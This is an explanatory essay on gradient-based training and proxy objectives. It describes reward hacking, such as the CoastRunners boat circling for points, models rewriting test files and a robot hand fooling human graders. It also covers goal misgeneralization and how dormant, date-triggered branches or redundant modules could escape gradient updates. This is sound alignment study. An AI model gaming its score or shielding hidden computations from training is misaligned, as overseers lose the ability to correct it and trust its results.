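# Exact credit for a proxy objective and fidelity to intended behaviour

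## The two claims and the terms they use

Gradient descent is the standard method for training neural networks, the kind of program behind today's language models, image classifiers and game-playing agents. A neural network turns an input into an output through a long chain of simple arithmetic operations, and its parameters are the numbers that determine what those operations do. Large language models have billions of parameters, too many for a programmer to set by hand. Training starts from more or less random values and changes them in small steps. At each step, the training program calculates how a slight change in each parameter would alter a numerical score of the network's performance.

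Some writers on AI safety are hopeful because that calculation is precise. They argue that if developers can trace how much each parameter contributes to the score, they should be able to shape an AI system to do what they want. Others object that scoring well is different from doing what developers want.

### Parameters, losses, rewards and steps

Hanada (2026), in *Deep Learning for Physicists*, introduces training with the example of a program that tells photographs of dogs from photographs of cats. A colour picture of 100 by 100 pixels is 30,000 numbers, three for each pixel, and from these the network should output 0 for a dog and 1 for a cat. People have labelled every picture beforehand with the right answer. The loss is a formula that measures how far the network's outputs are from the right answers, so lower is better. The average squared difference is one simple choice. Hanada remarks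 that this is conceptually no different from fitting a line or a curve to points on a graph.

Write θ for the whole list of parameters and L(θ) for the loss. The gradient, ∇L(θ), is the list of rates at which the loss changes as each parameter changes slightly. A training step replaces the old parameters with new ones:

θ_new = θ − η∇L(θ)

Here η is a small positive number that sets the size of the step. Each step slightly lowers the parameters whose increase would raise the loss, and slightly raises those whose increase would lower it. An algorithm called backpropagation calculates the entire gradient in one backward pass through the network. Each step normally uses a random sample of the training examples, and training repeats the step many times. Credit assignment is the general problem of working out how much each parameter, or each action, contributed to a score. "Exact credit" is shorthand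 for the credit assignment that the gradient provides.

Developers then test the network on pictures they held back from training. Hanada explains that a network could memorize its training pictures, so a perfect score on those would not guarantee good results on new ones.

For many tasks, such as choosing every move in a video game, nobody can supply the right answers. Reinforcement learning uses a reward instead. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Bista, 2026) presents it as a framework for making sequential decisions when consequences are delayed. The network, now called an agent, acts in an environment and receives numerical rewards for how well it does. Training changes the network's parameters to raise the agent's expected reward. Since a game engine has no convenient derivative, common methods estimate the gradient from a sample of the agent's attempts. The grader is whatever assigns the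 score in training or testing, and may be a program, a set of tests, a person or another model.

### Why designers train on a stand-in

The intended behaviour is what the designers want the system to do, including in situations they never scored. They cannot put it into the formula above, because the formula needs a number for every attempt. So they substitute something measurable, which is called the proxy objective.

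Dharna, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *AI Finds A Way*, a collection of surprising results from machine learning, give two reasons why designers often have to use a proxy. The true objective may be too hard to write down, as with keeping a suitably polite tone in conversation, or success may be too rare to learn from. Their example of the second is NetHack, a 1987 dungeon game in which the player must fetch an amulet from the bottom of a maze and carry it back to the surface. A program can easily detect a win, but agents win so rarely that researchers usually train them on the game's running score instead, which rises with monsters killed, gold collected and levels descended. In a 2021 competition, many high-scoring agents stayed in the early levels and killed monsters over and over.

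*Alignment via Generalization* (2026) defines the alignment problem as the gap between what designers want and the proxy a system learns from. The size of this gap varies considerably by task. *Countdown-Code* (2026) points out that the proxy and the true objective nearly coincide when a grader checks the final answer to a mathematics problem against a known solution. The gap is much wider when the objective is politeness.

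### Precision and fidelity

People often conflate two claims when they argue about whether training on a proxy objective produces the intended behaviour. The precision claim is that gradients optimize the given objective precisely. The fidelity claim is that the trained system pursues what its designers intended. A person can fully accept the precision claim and still doubt the fidelity claim, and much of the dispute is over how far the first supports the second.

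The question is prominent because of a comparison with natural selection. Selection favoured ancestors who left more descendants, yet it produced humans who use contraception. In *Brittle Unpredictable Proxies*, an online supplement to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that AI developers are in the position of natural selection, not of an engineer who designs a machine for a purpose. They expect training to leave AIs with messy, mistargeted drives.

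A common reply is that selection is much less precise than training. It acts on whole organisms, so the number of offspring an animal leaves affects all its genes together, useful and harmful alike. Pope (2023), in *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn*, adds that what a generation of animals learns is lost when they die, while differences in reproductive success shift the balance of traits only slightly. Training, by contrast, adjusts each parameter separately, in a direction computed for it. *Adaptation by Cumulative Selection* (2026) still classes gradient descent as a form of cumulative selection, acting on parameters, but concedes that the gradient biases the variation and that nobody would call the process natural selection. The difference is therefore real, but how much it matters depends on what else has to go right.

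### Four links from precision to fidelity

To get from the gradient to a system that behaves as its designers intended, four things have to hold:

1. Credit: the gradient matches the measured score, so that the rates it lists are the true effects of small changes in the parameters.
2. Improvement: repeated steps raise that score across the training tasks, and not merely on the latest sample of examples.
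3. Scoring: the score matches the intention, so that behaviour which scores well is behaviour the designers wanted.
4. Carry-over: what the system learned in training carries over to new situations.

Exact credit concerns the credit link. It also helps the improvement link, because a small step along an accurate gradient improves the score on the examples used to compute that gradient. But it does not guarantee improvement, because a step may be too long, a sample may be unrepresentative, or a reinforcement-learning agent may never find the behaviour that would earn the most reward, as with the amulet in NetHack.

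Exact credit can support scoring and carry-over only indirectly, if at all, for instance by making it easier to train a correction once somebody has noticed a fault. Designers choose the L in the formula for a training step, and calculating its gradient does not check whether they chose well. L also covers only the examples or attempts that went into it. The contraception case shows why this matters for the comparison with evolution. Selection favoured traits that led to offspring in the conditions under which it operated, and the mismatch appeared when conditions changed. That is a failure of carry-over, and it is not obvious that a more precise method working under the same ancestral conditions would have prevented it.

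### The boat that did not finish the race

The best-known illustration comes from *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016), a short OpenAI post by Jack Clark and Dario Amodei. OpenAI had trained a reinforcement-learning agent on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Most people take the aim to be finishing the course quickly, preferably ahead of the other boats. But the game awards points for hitting targets along the route, not for progress around the course. OpenAI assumed that the score would reflect the informal goal of finishing, so it included the game in an internal benchmark for racing games.

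The agent settled in an isolated lagoon, where it turned in a wide circle and repeatedly knocked over the same three targets, timing its movement to hit them as they reappeared. It repeatedly caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way on the track. Its score was on average 20 percent higher than human players' scores, and higher than anyone could reach by completing the course normally.

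The credit link held well enough for the purpose. OpenAI did not report checking the gradients, which are usually estimates in reinforcement learning, but they must have been serviceable for the agent to outscore people by a fifth. The improvement link clearly held, since the score went up and stayed up. The scoring link failed in the lagoon, where targets returned faster than a boat could find new ones by racing, so a high score did not require finishing the race. The episode doesn't show whether the carry-over link held, because OpenAI described the agent only in the game on which it had trained.

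More accurate credit would not have sent the boat to the finishing line and, if anything, would have brought it to the lagoon sooner. The reward formula was only partly responsible for the failure. Dharna and colleagues observe that the agent would probably not have learned to circle if the targets had been placed a little differently or there had been no lagoon. Whether a score matches an intention depends on the environment as well as the rule for awarding points, so a designer who reads only the rule may see nothing wrong with it.

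The case is useful evidence even if it was easy to fix. OpenAI proposed remedies, including having the agent imitate human players, and suggested that a very small amount of human feedback might have stopped the circling. That is plausible, but human graders can also judge poorly. Dharna and colleagues retell an experiment in which people watched a simulated robot hand on a screen and judged whether it was grasping an object. The trained hand ended up between the camera and the object, so it only appeared to be grasping it. The researchers solved this by adding visual cues that made depth easier to judge. In both cases the repair was to the score, not to the method for following it.

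### Wrong score, wrong lesson

Fidelity can fail in two ways while precision remains intact. The score may have been wrong, as it was for the boat, or the system may have learned the wrong behaviour from a correct score.

A wrong score typically leads to reward hacking, in which the system gets a high score by a route that the designers did not intend. *Countdown-Code* provides an unusually clear example, built for experiments. A language model has to solve an arithmetic puzzle by writing to a solution file, which a test file then checks. The proxy reward is 1 if the test file returns "True" without error and 0 otherwise. A separate true reward, which is not used in training, measures the output against the original problem. The model can earn the proxy reward by solving the puzzle, but also by changing the numbers or the target in the solution file until a trivial expression fits, or by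 rewriting the test so that everything passes. An attempt counts as reward hacking if its proxy reward is 1 and its true reward is 0. Outside such testbeds, nobody has access to the true reward.

Goal misgeneralization occurs when a system learns the wrong goal from correct scores. It behaves well in training, then competently pursues a different goal in new situations. *Goal Misgeneralization* (Shah, Varma and colleagues, 2022) describes an agent whose task was to visit coloured spheres in a particular order, which changed from episode to episode. During training, an expert bot shared the environment and visited the spheres correctly, and the agent learned to follow it. The researchers then replaced the expert with an "anti-expert" that always took a wrong order. The agent kept following the anti-expert, even though it lost reward with each mistake and those losses were among its observations.

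The reward here was correct, since the agent had only ever received it for visiting the spheres in the correct order. But as long as the other bot was an expert, following it led to the same behaviour as pursuing the correct order. Shah and colleagues describe the general case with two parameter settings, θ₁ and θ₂, which both perform well on the training data but behave differently elsewhere. Which one training arrives at depends on the network's built-in tendencies and on chance, including the random starting values. An exact gradient of the training score does not remove the ambiguity, because both settings can score equally well.

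Shah and colleagues' definition of goal misgeneralization excludes plain incompetence. The system must still have the abilities that the intended task requires, while its behaviour fits some other goal. When they flipped the agent's view upside down, it got stuck near the top of the map, and they do not count this as goal misgeneralization because the agent no longer did anything coherent. "Goal" here describes behaviour, and they explicitly do not assume that the system has an inner representation of the goal or a desire to reach it. Competence can make the outcome worse. The agent got far less reward by following the anti-expert than it would have by standing still or moving at random.

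*Alignment via Generalization* draws the boundary differently. It counts the choice of training data as part of the proxy, along with the loss function, so by its account the agent with the expert bot also had a faulty proxy. The two failures can also occur together, as *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) notes, when designers specify a goal imperfectly and the system then generalizes badly even from that. They are still worth distinguishing because they need different fixes. More practice on the same course would not have fixed the boat's behaviour, but more varied practice did fix the problem in another experiment by Shah and colleagues. Agents in a small grid world earned a point for each apple, lost one for each collision with a monster, and could pick up shields for protection. Agents trained only on 25-step episodes, when monsters were nearly always present, kept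 gathering shields at the expense of apples after the monsters had gone. Agents trained with the same reward on 100-step episodes had experienced a world without monsters, and they went back to collecting apples.

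## What a gradient calculates and what it leaves out

The first of the four links, from the gradient to the measured score, holds in supervised training, where every example comes with an answer marked as right. A network small enough to work out by hand shows why this link holds and how little follows from it.

### The chain rule in a network with two weights

Suppose a network has one input, x, and two parameters, w₁ and w₂. It multiplies x by w₁ to get an intermediate value h, then multiplies h by w₂ to get the output, so y = w₂·w₁·x. With x = 1, w₁ = 2 and w₂ = 3, h is 2 and y is 6. The loss is ½(y − t)², where t is the label. The designers want an output of 7, but whoever prepared the data typed 5 as the label by mistake, so the loss is ½(6 − 5)² = 0.5.

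Backpropagation applies the chain rule of calculus, starting from the loss and working back towards the input. Under this rule, when a change passes through several operations in a row, the overall rate of change is the product of the rates at each operation.

1. The loss changes with the output at the rate y − t, which is 1.
2. The output changes with w₂ at the rate h, which is 2. So the loss changes with w₂ at the rate 1 × 2 = 2.
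3. The output changes with h at the rate w₂, which is 3. So the loss changes with h at the rate 1 × 3 = 3.
4. The intermediate value h changes with w₁ at the rate x, which is 1. So the loss changes with w₁ at the rate 3 × 1 = 3.

The gradient is therefore 3 for w₁ and 2 for w₂. Raising w₁ from 2 to 2.01 raises the output to 6.03 and the loss to 0.53045. The loss increases by 0.03045, compared with the 0.03 that the gradient predicts. As the change in w₁ gets smaller, this discrepancy shrinks much faster than the change itself, and in this sense the gradient is exact.

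One could also find these rates by changing each parameter in turn and rerunning the network, but a model with a billion parameters would need a billion extra runs for every training step. Backpropagation avoids this by reusing its results. It uses the rate from step 1 for both weights, and in a deeper network it uses the rates at each layer to calculate those for all the layers before it. This reuse loses no accuracy apart from rounding.

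If the label is corrected to 7, step 1 gives 6 − 7 = −1 and every later product changes sign, so the gradient is −3 for w₁ and −2 for w₂. The credit is just as exact as before. With a step size of 0.01, training on the mistaken label changes the weights to 1.97 and 2.98 and lowers the output to about 5.87. The measured loss falls from 0.5 to about 0.38, while the loss against the intended answer rises from 0.5 to about 0.64. Training on the correct label would have raised the output to about 6.13. The calculation uses the label only as a number and includes no information about whether it is the intended one.

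### Small changes, summed over a batch

*Gradient hacking is extremely difficult* (2023), a post from the AI safety company Conjecture, describes backpropagation as computing the exact local sensitivity of the loss to each parameter. "Local" means that the rates hold only at the current parameter values and for infinitesimal changes. Training takes finite steps, so a step can be too long even when the gradient is correct. In the two-weight network with the label 5, a step size of 0.5 would change the weights to 0.5 and 2 and the output to 1, raising the loss from 0.5 to 8.

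Credit also does not pass from one training step to another. Conjecture notes that gradient descent cannot trade a higher loss now for a lower one later. A change gets no credit for a benefit that would appear only after ten further changes.

The gradient is also computed on a particular batch of examples. If a batch contains the same input twice, labelled once 5 and once 7, and the model outputs 6, the two contributions cancel and the gradient is zero, even though the output matches neither label. On average, though, the gradient of a random batch equals the gradient for the whole training set.

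The gradient also sums effects within a single example. Language models process text as tokens, which are words or parts of words, and use the same parameters at every position, so the gradient for a parameter adds up its effects across all positions. Suppose an example contains both arithmetic and verse, and raising a parameter would lower the loss on the arithmetic by 3 units per unit of change but raise the loss on the verse by 2. The gradient reflects only the net decrease of 1. The developers may care far more about the verse, but that preference doesn't affect the update unless they gave the verse more weight in the loss.

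Even when the gradient is exact, the change a training program makes to the parameters may differ from it. Programs commonly clip very large gradients for numerical reasons, and popular optimizers rescale each parameter's gradient using a running record of earlier ones. These adjustments usually help training.

### Two modules doing the same job

Redundant modules show that gradient descent is not just a faster way of trying mutations and keeping the good ones, as the comparison with natural selection might suggest.

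Suppose a network contains two copies of a module, with outputs a and b, and uses their average as its answer. Both outputs are 6 and the label is 5. The network also performs very badly whenever the copies disagree, which we can represent with a penalty of 50(a − b)². The starting loss is 0.5. Lowering only a to 5 raises the loss to just over 50, while lowering both to 5 brings it to zero. A random mutation would rarely change both copies by the same amount, so a process that tested one mutation at a time would tend to leave both unchanged. The starting gradient is 0.5 for each output, so a training step lowers them together.

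Some researchers have asked whether redundancy could nevertheless protect part of a network from training. In the discussion of *obstacles to gradient hacking*, an Alignment Forum post, one commenter proposed a design in which either of two modules is enough to produce a given output. Changing any single weight would then not change the output, so the gradients should be close to zero. A reply gave a short proof that this design has a limit. Let C(a, b) be a smooth function that combines the two outputs, and suppose that both of its partial derivatives are zero wherever a equals b. Define g(v) = C(v, v), the result when both modules output v. The derivative of g is the sum of those two partial derivatives, so it is zero for every v, and g is constant. The modules would therefore be protected from training only if their shared output had no effect on the result.

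The proof rules out protection at every value, but not over a limited range. *Learning Important Features Through Propagating Activation Differences* (Shrikumar, Greenside and Kundaje, 2017) gives an example in which a network's output rises with the sum of two inputs until the sum reaches 1, then stays flat. When both inputs are 1, setting either to 0 does not change the output, and the gradient for each is zero. Setting both to 0 reduces the output from 1 to 0. The paper is about explaining a network's predictions, but the same arithmetic applies to two modules inside a network. If the label were 0, switching off both modules would remove the whole error, yet each would receive zero gradient from that example.

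Both commenters were partly right. A gradient has an advantage over testing mutations one at a time because it includes the combined effect of small changes to many parameters, but it leaves out the effect of large combined changes.

Even in the favourable case, training is slow. The penalty for disagreement is so steep that step sizes above 0.01 would make any small difference between the copies grow with each step. Below that limit, training still moves in the right direction, but each step removes at most half a percent of the shared error.

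### Computations that never affect the score

A gradient can also be zero because a computation makes no difference to the score. Many networks use a unit called a ReLU, which passes on a positive input unchanged and outputs zero otherwise. Shrikumar and colleagues note that the backward pass sends no gradient through the unit when its input is negative.

If a branch of a network becomes active only when the input mentions a particular date, and no training example mentions that date, the branch outputs zero throughout training and the parameters used only in that branch receive a gradient of zero. Zero is the correct gradient, since small changes to those parameters would not change the training loss. But it gives no information about what the network will do when an input mentions the date.

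Such a branch might not survive. It may share parameters with active computations, and training will change those parameters for other reasons. Developers also often use weight decay, which shrinks every parameter slightly at each step, even those that don't affect the loss. Whether these pressures would remove a hidden plan is disputed, but a gradient from examples on which the plan has no effect would not remove it.

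Even a computation that is always active gets credit only through what it contributes to the output. In the two-weight network with a label of 6, weights of 2 and 3 would give zero loss and a zero gradient, and so would weights of 1 and 6. If designers prefer one internal route to the other, they have to find a way to make the score reflect that preference.

### Estimating the gradient of a reward

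In reinforcement learning, the backward pass usually has no derivative to start from. Software tests and game engines, for example, don't supply one. A reward model, a network trained to predict people's ratings, does, but the language model being trained has to choose discrete tokens before its output can be rated, and the derivative can't pass back through that choice.

Policy-gradient methods get around this by changing how probable each response is. Write π(y|x) for the probability that the model gives response y to prompt x, and R(x, y) for the reward. For a given prompt, the expected reward J is the sum over all possible responses of π(y|x)·R(x, y). The reward for a fixed response does not depend on the parameters, so only the probabilities need differentiating. Since the gradient of π equals π times the gradient of log π, the result is an average over the model's own responses:

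∇J(θ) = E[ R(x, y) ∇ log π(y|x) ]

Backpropagation calculates ∇ log π(y|x) exactly for any response the model has produced, and the reward multiplies it. The E is an average over every possible response. There are too many to list, so the training program estimates the average from a few samples, which makes the method inexact.

Sutton, McAllester and colleagues (2000), in *Policy Gradient Methods for Reinforcement Learning with Function Approximation*, proved a general version for agents that act repeatedly in changing situations:

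∂ρ/∂θ = Σₛ d(s) Σₐ (∂π(s, a)/∂θ) Q(s, a)

Here ρ is the agent's long-run performance, d(s) is how often it is in situation s, π(s, a) is the probability that it takes action a there, and Q(s, a) is the reward expected afterwards. The theorem shows that the formula needs no derivative of d(s), even though changing the agent's behaviour also changes which situations it meets. This makes it possible to estimate the gradient from the agent's own experience. Sutton and colleagues also proved that, under suitable conditions, a method of this kind converges to a locally optimal policy, though a much better policy may exist elsewhere.

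To see the noise in a small example, suppose a model answers a question correctly with probability 0.1, and a single parameter sets that probability through the standard logistic curve. A correct answer earns 1 and a wrong one earns 0. The true gradient is 0.1 × 0.9 = 0.09. An estimate from a single attempt is 0.9 one time in ten and 0 otherwise, so the estimates average 0.09 but none of them equals it.

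Developers reduce the noise by subtracting a baseline, roughly the expected reward, from the actual reward. The difference is called the advantage. With a baseline of 0.1, the estimate in the example becomes 0.81 for a correct answer and 0.01 for a wrong one, which still averages 0.09 but varies less. *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) explains that the term added by the baseline must average to zero, and that otherwise the gradient is biased and training can end at a worse policy. A baseline that depends only on the prompt meets this condition.

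One widely used method, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples several attempts at the same prompt. It calculates each attempt's advantage by subtracting the group's average reward from the attempt's reward and dividing by the group's standard deviation, a measure of spread. If two attempts out of eight succeed, each success has an advantage of about 1.7 and each failure about −0.6. If all eight fail, their rewards are equal, so the prompt contributes no reward signal.

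More samples would reduce the noise, but rare successes would still count for little. *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (Shang, Strauss and colleagues, 2026) analyses a simplified model in which training uses the exact gradient of the expected reward, so there is no sampling error. Even then, improbable responses have a negligible influence, because the gradient scales each response's contribution by its probability. In the example above, a correct answer with a probability of 0.001 would produce a true gradient of about 0.001. NetHack players' programs face much the same problem with the amulet.

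### One score for thousands of tokens

Backpropagation assigns credit to parameters by calculating how each one affects the probability of what the model wrote, but it does not assign credit to actions, which for a language model are individual tokens.

The log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens, each given the prompt and the tokens before it. When the grader gives only one score at the end, that score multiplies the entire sum, so every token gets the same multiplier, whatever it contributed. *AlphaGo Podcast Errata* (Jang, 2026) shows that the basic formula is the same whether one treats the response as a single action or each token as a separate one. *Modularized Reinforcement Learning on LLMs* (2026) attributes the noisy estimates of early methods to the shared multiplier.

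If a model makes a hundred attempts at a mathematics problem and three reach the right answer, training makes every token in those three attempts more likely, including any wrong turns. Andrej Karpathy, a founding member of OpenAI, complained on the Dwarkesh Podcast in October 2025 that this was "sucking supervision through a straw".

As tasks have grown, a single reward at the end has had to cover longer sequences of actions. *From Reasoning to Agentic* (Zhang, 2026), a survey of methods for assigning credit in language models, puts a response to an easy mathematics problem at around 500 tokens and one to a hard competition problem at 10,000 to more than 30,000. Agents that use tools may take over a hundred turns. In one set-up for fixing software, they averaged about 64 turns and 131,000 tokens. If an agent makes one wrong tool call on its third turn and fails, the dozens of correct actions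 that follow get the same penalty as the mistake.

Karpathy's complaint is fair for a single attempt, but it is less damaging over many. A wrong turn that reduces the chance of success will appear more often in failed attempts than in successful ones, so its credit is negative on average, which is why the method works. The estimate is still noisy, and Jang works out how the noise can grow with length. For a response of T tokens, the variance of the estimate includes T terms for individual tokens and T(T − 1)/2 terms for pairs of tokens, which is almost 50 million pairs at 10,000 tokens. In the worst case, when the tokens' contributions all vary together, the variance grows with the square of the length.

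A pass-or-fail reward also carries little information. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* (2025) compares it with pre-training, in which a model learns to predict the next token of existing text. Pre-training supplies roughly 3 bits of new information per token for most of its course. A pass-or-fail result supplies at most 1 bit for a whole attempt, which may run to more than 10,000 tokens. These figures are upper limits on what a model could learn, and a bit about whether it succeeded may be more useful than a bit about the wording of an online comment. Still, the gap is large enough that it is hard to consider the two kinds of training equally precise.

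An alternative is to train a second network to estimate, at each token, how well the attempt is likely to turn out. *Token-Level Credit Assignment via In-Context Value Learning* (2026) describes the trade-off between relying on observed rewards, which keeps the estimate unbiased but noisy, and relying on learned values, which reduces noise but introduces bias wherever those values are wrong. Developers can balance the two, but they still get only an estimate of each token's true credit.

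The records of an agent's attempts sometimes don't show whether a different action would have been better. Zhang constructs a case in which a hidden coin determines which of two actions an agent takes, and every recorded attempt earns the full reward. In one possible world, switching to the other action would have done harm only when the coin came up heads, and in another, only when it came up tails. The records are identical, but the action that is better on average differs between the two worlds. To find out which action is better, someone would have to restore the agent and its surroundings to the same state and try the alternative. Policy gradients don't require this test for each attempt, but they have no results to average for an alternative the agent never tries.

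### Lucky guesses and random rewards

A grader that checks only the final answer also gives equal credit to good and bad reasoning. *Spurious Advantage Hidden in GRPO* (2026) examines tasks with a limited set of possible answers, where guessing often succeeds. A guessed answer gets the same high advantage as a reasoned one, which can teach the model to guess. Shang and colleagues point out that rewards for mathematics usually leave the intermediate steps unchecked. The noise argument is weaker here than it was for wrong turns, because if guessing doesn't lower the reward on the training problems, more attempts will not reveal the habit.

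Training on random rewards tests how closely practice follows the formula. If the reward doesn't depend on the response, the expected reward is the same for all parameters, so its true gradient is zero and training should produce no systematic improvement. But *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of training with unreliable graders, describes an experiment in which Qwen2.5-Math-7B, a small language model for mathematics, gained 21.4 percentage points on the MATH-500 test after training on random rewards, compared with 29.1 after training on correct ones.

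One proposed explanation is that the updates depart from the formula. Common algorithms use clipping, which limits how far a token's probability can change in one update, relative to its old value. *Exploration vs Exploitation* (2025) explains that this allows larger absolute increases for tokens that are already likely. Under a limit of 20 percent, a probability of 0.5 can rise to 0.6, but one of 0.01 can rise only to 0.012. Training might therefore amplify the model's existing habits, some of which are useful in mathematics. Other researchers suspect that the model had already seen the test. When given 60 percent of each problem's text, it completed 54.6 percent of the problems in MATH-500, compared with 3.8 percent for a Llama model of similar size. A third group argues that the bias from clipping is too small to matter and offers the strength of the starting model as an explanation instead.

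*Checking the Checkers* treats the question as open because the studies used different prompts, models and clipping rules. Llama and OLMo2 models improved little or got worse, and the Qwen model's gains largely disappeared on a newer competition test. Rewards can still matter, but a rising test score is poor evidence that training has followed the reward precisely.

### How much of the precision claim is true

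The precision claim is true of supervised training in a limited form. Backpropagation gives the exact rate, up to rounding, at which the chosen loss on the sampled examples changes with each parameter, and a short enough step against a nonzero gradient will lower that loss. This includes pre-training, where every token of the text serves as a label.

For reinforcement learning, the claim is true only on average. If the samples come from the current model and the baseline meets its condition, the expected value of the basic policy-gradient estimate equals the gradient of the expected reward. Any single estimate may be far off, and clipping or an inaccurate learned value can bias the average. Each estimate still gives the parameters exact credit for making the sampled response more likely, but that credit is weighted by a score that may contain very little information about which parts of the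 response deserved it.

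## Theory of optimizing a flawed objective

Noise and shared credit make reinforcement learning imprecise, but better credit assignment would prevent only some of the ways a trained system can fail to behave as its designers intended. Several theorists have studied what happens when optimization works perfectly and only the objective is wrong.

### Three answers and a flawed score

Suppose a model can respond to a request by answering honestly, cheating or failing. The grader scores an honest answer 0.8, a cheating answer 1.0 and a failed answer 0. The designers value an honest answer at 1 and the others at 0. At the start, the model answers honestly with probability 0.45, cheats with probability 0.05 and fails with probability 0.50.

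Ideal optimization multiplies each starting probability by exp(score × t), where t measures the amount of optimization, then rescales the results so that they add up to 1. The same formula applies when developers train language models to maximize the expected score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model, as they often do. The penalty is usually a constant times the KL divergence, which is the logarithm of the ratio of each answer's new probability to its old one, averaged over the trained model's answers. When the constant is 1/t, the best achievable probabilities are exactly those in the table.

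| t | Honest | Cheating | Failed | Average proxy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 45% | 5% | 50% | 0.41 |
| 3.7 | 77% | 18% | 4% | 0.80 |
| 11 | 50% | 50% | 0% | 0.90 |
| 20 | 14% | 86% | 0% | 0.97 |

At first, honest and cheating answers both replace failures. Most of the gain comes from honest answers, because they start out nine times as common as cheating ones. Once the failures are almost gone, cheating answers can increase only by replacing honest ones. The honest share peaks at about 77 percent near t = 3.7 and falls to about 14 percent by t = 20, while the proxy score rises throughout.

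The turning point occurs when the average score reaches 0.8, the score of an honest answer. An answer with probability p gains probability at the rate p × (its score − the average score), so honest answers become more common while the average is below 0.8 and less common once it is above.

The fault is that the grader scores cheating 0.2 higher than honesty. Credit assignment adds no error, because the calculation has no sampling noise or clipping and credits every answer with exactly the grader's score. A more accurate optimizer would follow the 0.2 difference just as accurately as the rest of the score.

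This is an example of Goodhart's law, named after the economist Charles Goodhart, who was writing about British monetary policy. Karwowski, Bai and colleagues (2023), in *Goodhart's Law in Reinforcement Learning*, quote its popular form, "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". They give the example of exams, where marks normally track knowledge, but students with a strong enough incentive may find ways to raise their marks without learning more.

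The three answers also show why a designer might trust such a grader. Across the model's initial answers, the correlation between score and true value is 0.86. Nearly all of that agreement comes from the failures, which the grader and the designers both rate lowest, and optimization removes these first. Among the remaining answers, higher-scoring ones are worse. *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026) defines overoptimization as the regime in which raising the proxy reward strictly lowers the true reward. Researchers have also measured this pattern in language models.

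### Attributes that the score leaves out

A proxy can also be flawed because it is incomplete. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, model the world as a list of attributes that a person cares about. The person's utility rises with every attribute, but limited resources prevent all of them from being high at once. A robot receives a proxy that covers only some of the attributes and keeps changing the world until the proxy is as high as possible.

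Their first theorem is that if this process settles, every omitted attribute ends at its lowest possible value. If an omitted attribute were still above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy and score higher, so the process would not yet have settled.

They illustrate the model with a system that recommends online content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community well-being. Utility is the sum of these four attributes, whose squares cannot add up to more than 100. Utility is highest, at 20, when each attribute is 5. Suppose the proxy includes only revenue and engagement, and the system starts with 1 for each of those and 7 for each of the others, which gives a utility of 16. Shifting resources evenly towards the two measured attributes first raises utility to 20.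 But the proxy keeps rising until each measured attribute is about 7.1 and the others are zero, which lowers utility to about 14.1.

The loss is limited in this case, since the robot gains nothing by pushing an attribute below zero. The second theorem gives the conditions for unlimited loss. For any level of utility, the feasible states that reach at least that level must form a closed and bounded set, and at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough. Under some technical assumptions, the first condition holds if returns diminish, meaning that each further unit of resources spent on an attribute adds less and less utility as the attribute grows. In the proof, one of the states that the person would find acceptable has the highest proxy score. The robot can beat that score by taking a little more from an omitted attribute, so full optimization must end outside the acceptable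 set.

This result depends mostly on the assumption of competition for resources, which is plausible for a recommendation system with a fixed number of slots on a page but less obviously true of a language model, where better spelling need not come at the expense of honesty. Wang and Huang (2026), in *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation*, reach a related conclusion from five axioms, including finite resources. They prove that an optimized agent will put too little effort into any aspect of quality that its evaluation does not cover. They add that coverage shrinks towards zero as agents get more tools, because the number of aspects of quality grows combinatorially while evaluation costs grow at most linearly with the number of tools.

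Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also prove that two remedies work within their model. The first is to hold every omitted attribute constant, so that any gain in the proxy is a real gain, though they concede that this is difficult without a full list of those attributes. The second is to revise the proxy regularly so that it covers whatever matters most at the time. This guarantees improvement if the robot wastes no resources and changes the world slowly enough for people to respond. Without the assumption about waste, the best guarantee comes from switching the robot off immediately, which yields no gain. The harm in the original theorems therefore depends on the proxy being fixed as well as incomplete.

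### When a proxy cannot be hacked

In *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, Skalse, Howe and colleagues (2022) investigate when a proxy can be simpler than the true objective but never conflict with it. They compare policies, which are rules that give the probability of each action in each situation. They call two reward functions hackable if one policy earns more than another under the first function but less under the second, and unhackable if no such pair of policies exists.

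Their example is a robot that cleans an attic, a bedroom and a kitchen, each worth 1 to its owner. A proxy that assigns 1 to the attic and 1 to the bedroom is unhackable, even though it omits the kitchen. A proxy that rewards only the attic is hackable, since it ranks cleaning the attic alone above cleaning the other two rooms. Including every room but giving them the wrong values can also be harmless or harmful. If the attic, bedroom and kitchen are really worth 1, 1.5 and 2, assigning 1 to each causes no conflict. If the kitchen is worth 3 instead, the same proxy wrongly ranks cleaning the attic and bedroom above cleaning the kitchen alone.

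These robots either clean a room or do not, but the result is different when policies can use any probabilities. Skalse and colleagues prove that if the available policies include an open set (a policy and every small variation of it), an unhackable proxy must either rank all the policies exactly as the true reward does or give them all the same value. The proof uses the fact that expected reward is a linear function of how often a policy takes each action in each situation. If two linear functions never rank two points of an open region in opposite orders, they must increase in the same direction, unless one is constant.

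The three-answer example shows why, since moving one percentage point of probability from honest answers to cheating raises the expected proxy score by 0.002 but lowers the true value by 0.01. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) derives the same theorem from gradients. Unless the gradients of the two rewards point the same way wherever neither is zero, some small change to the policy raises one reward and lowers the other. Estimating the proxy's gradient more accurately does not change its direction.

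Skalse and colleagues also prove a more encouraging result, that for any finite set of policies, such as those that never choose at random, there is an unhackable proxy that does not just copy the true ranking. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a missing condition that the policies must not all lie on one line when each is plotted by how often it takes each action in each situation. This exception is minor, but the theorem proves only that such a proxy exists, which does not help a designer who cannot write down the true reward.

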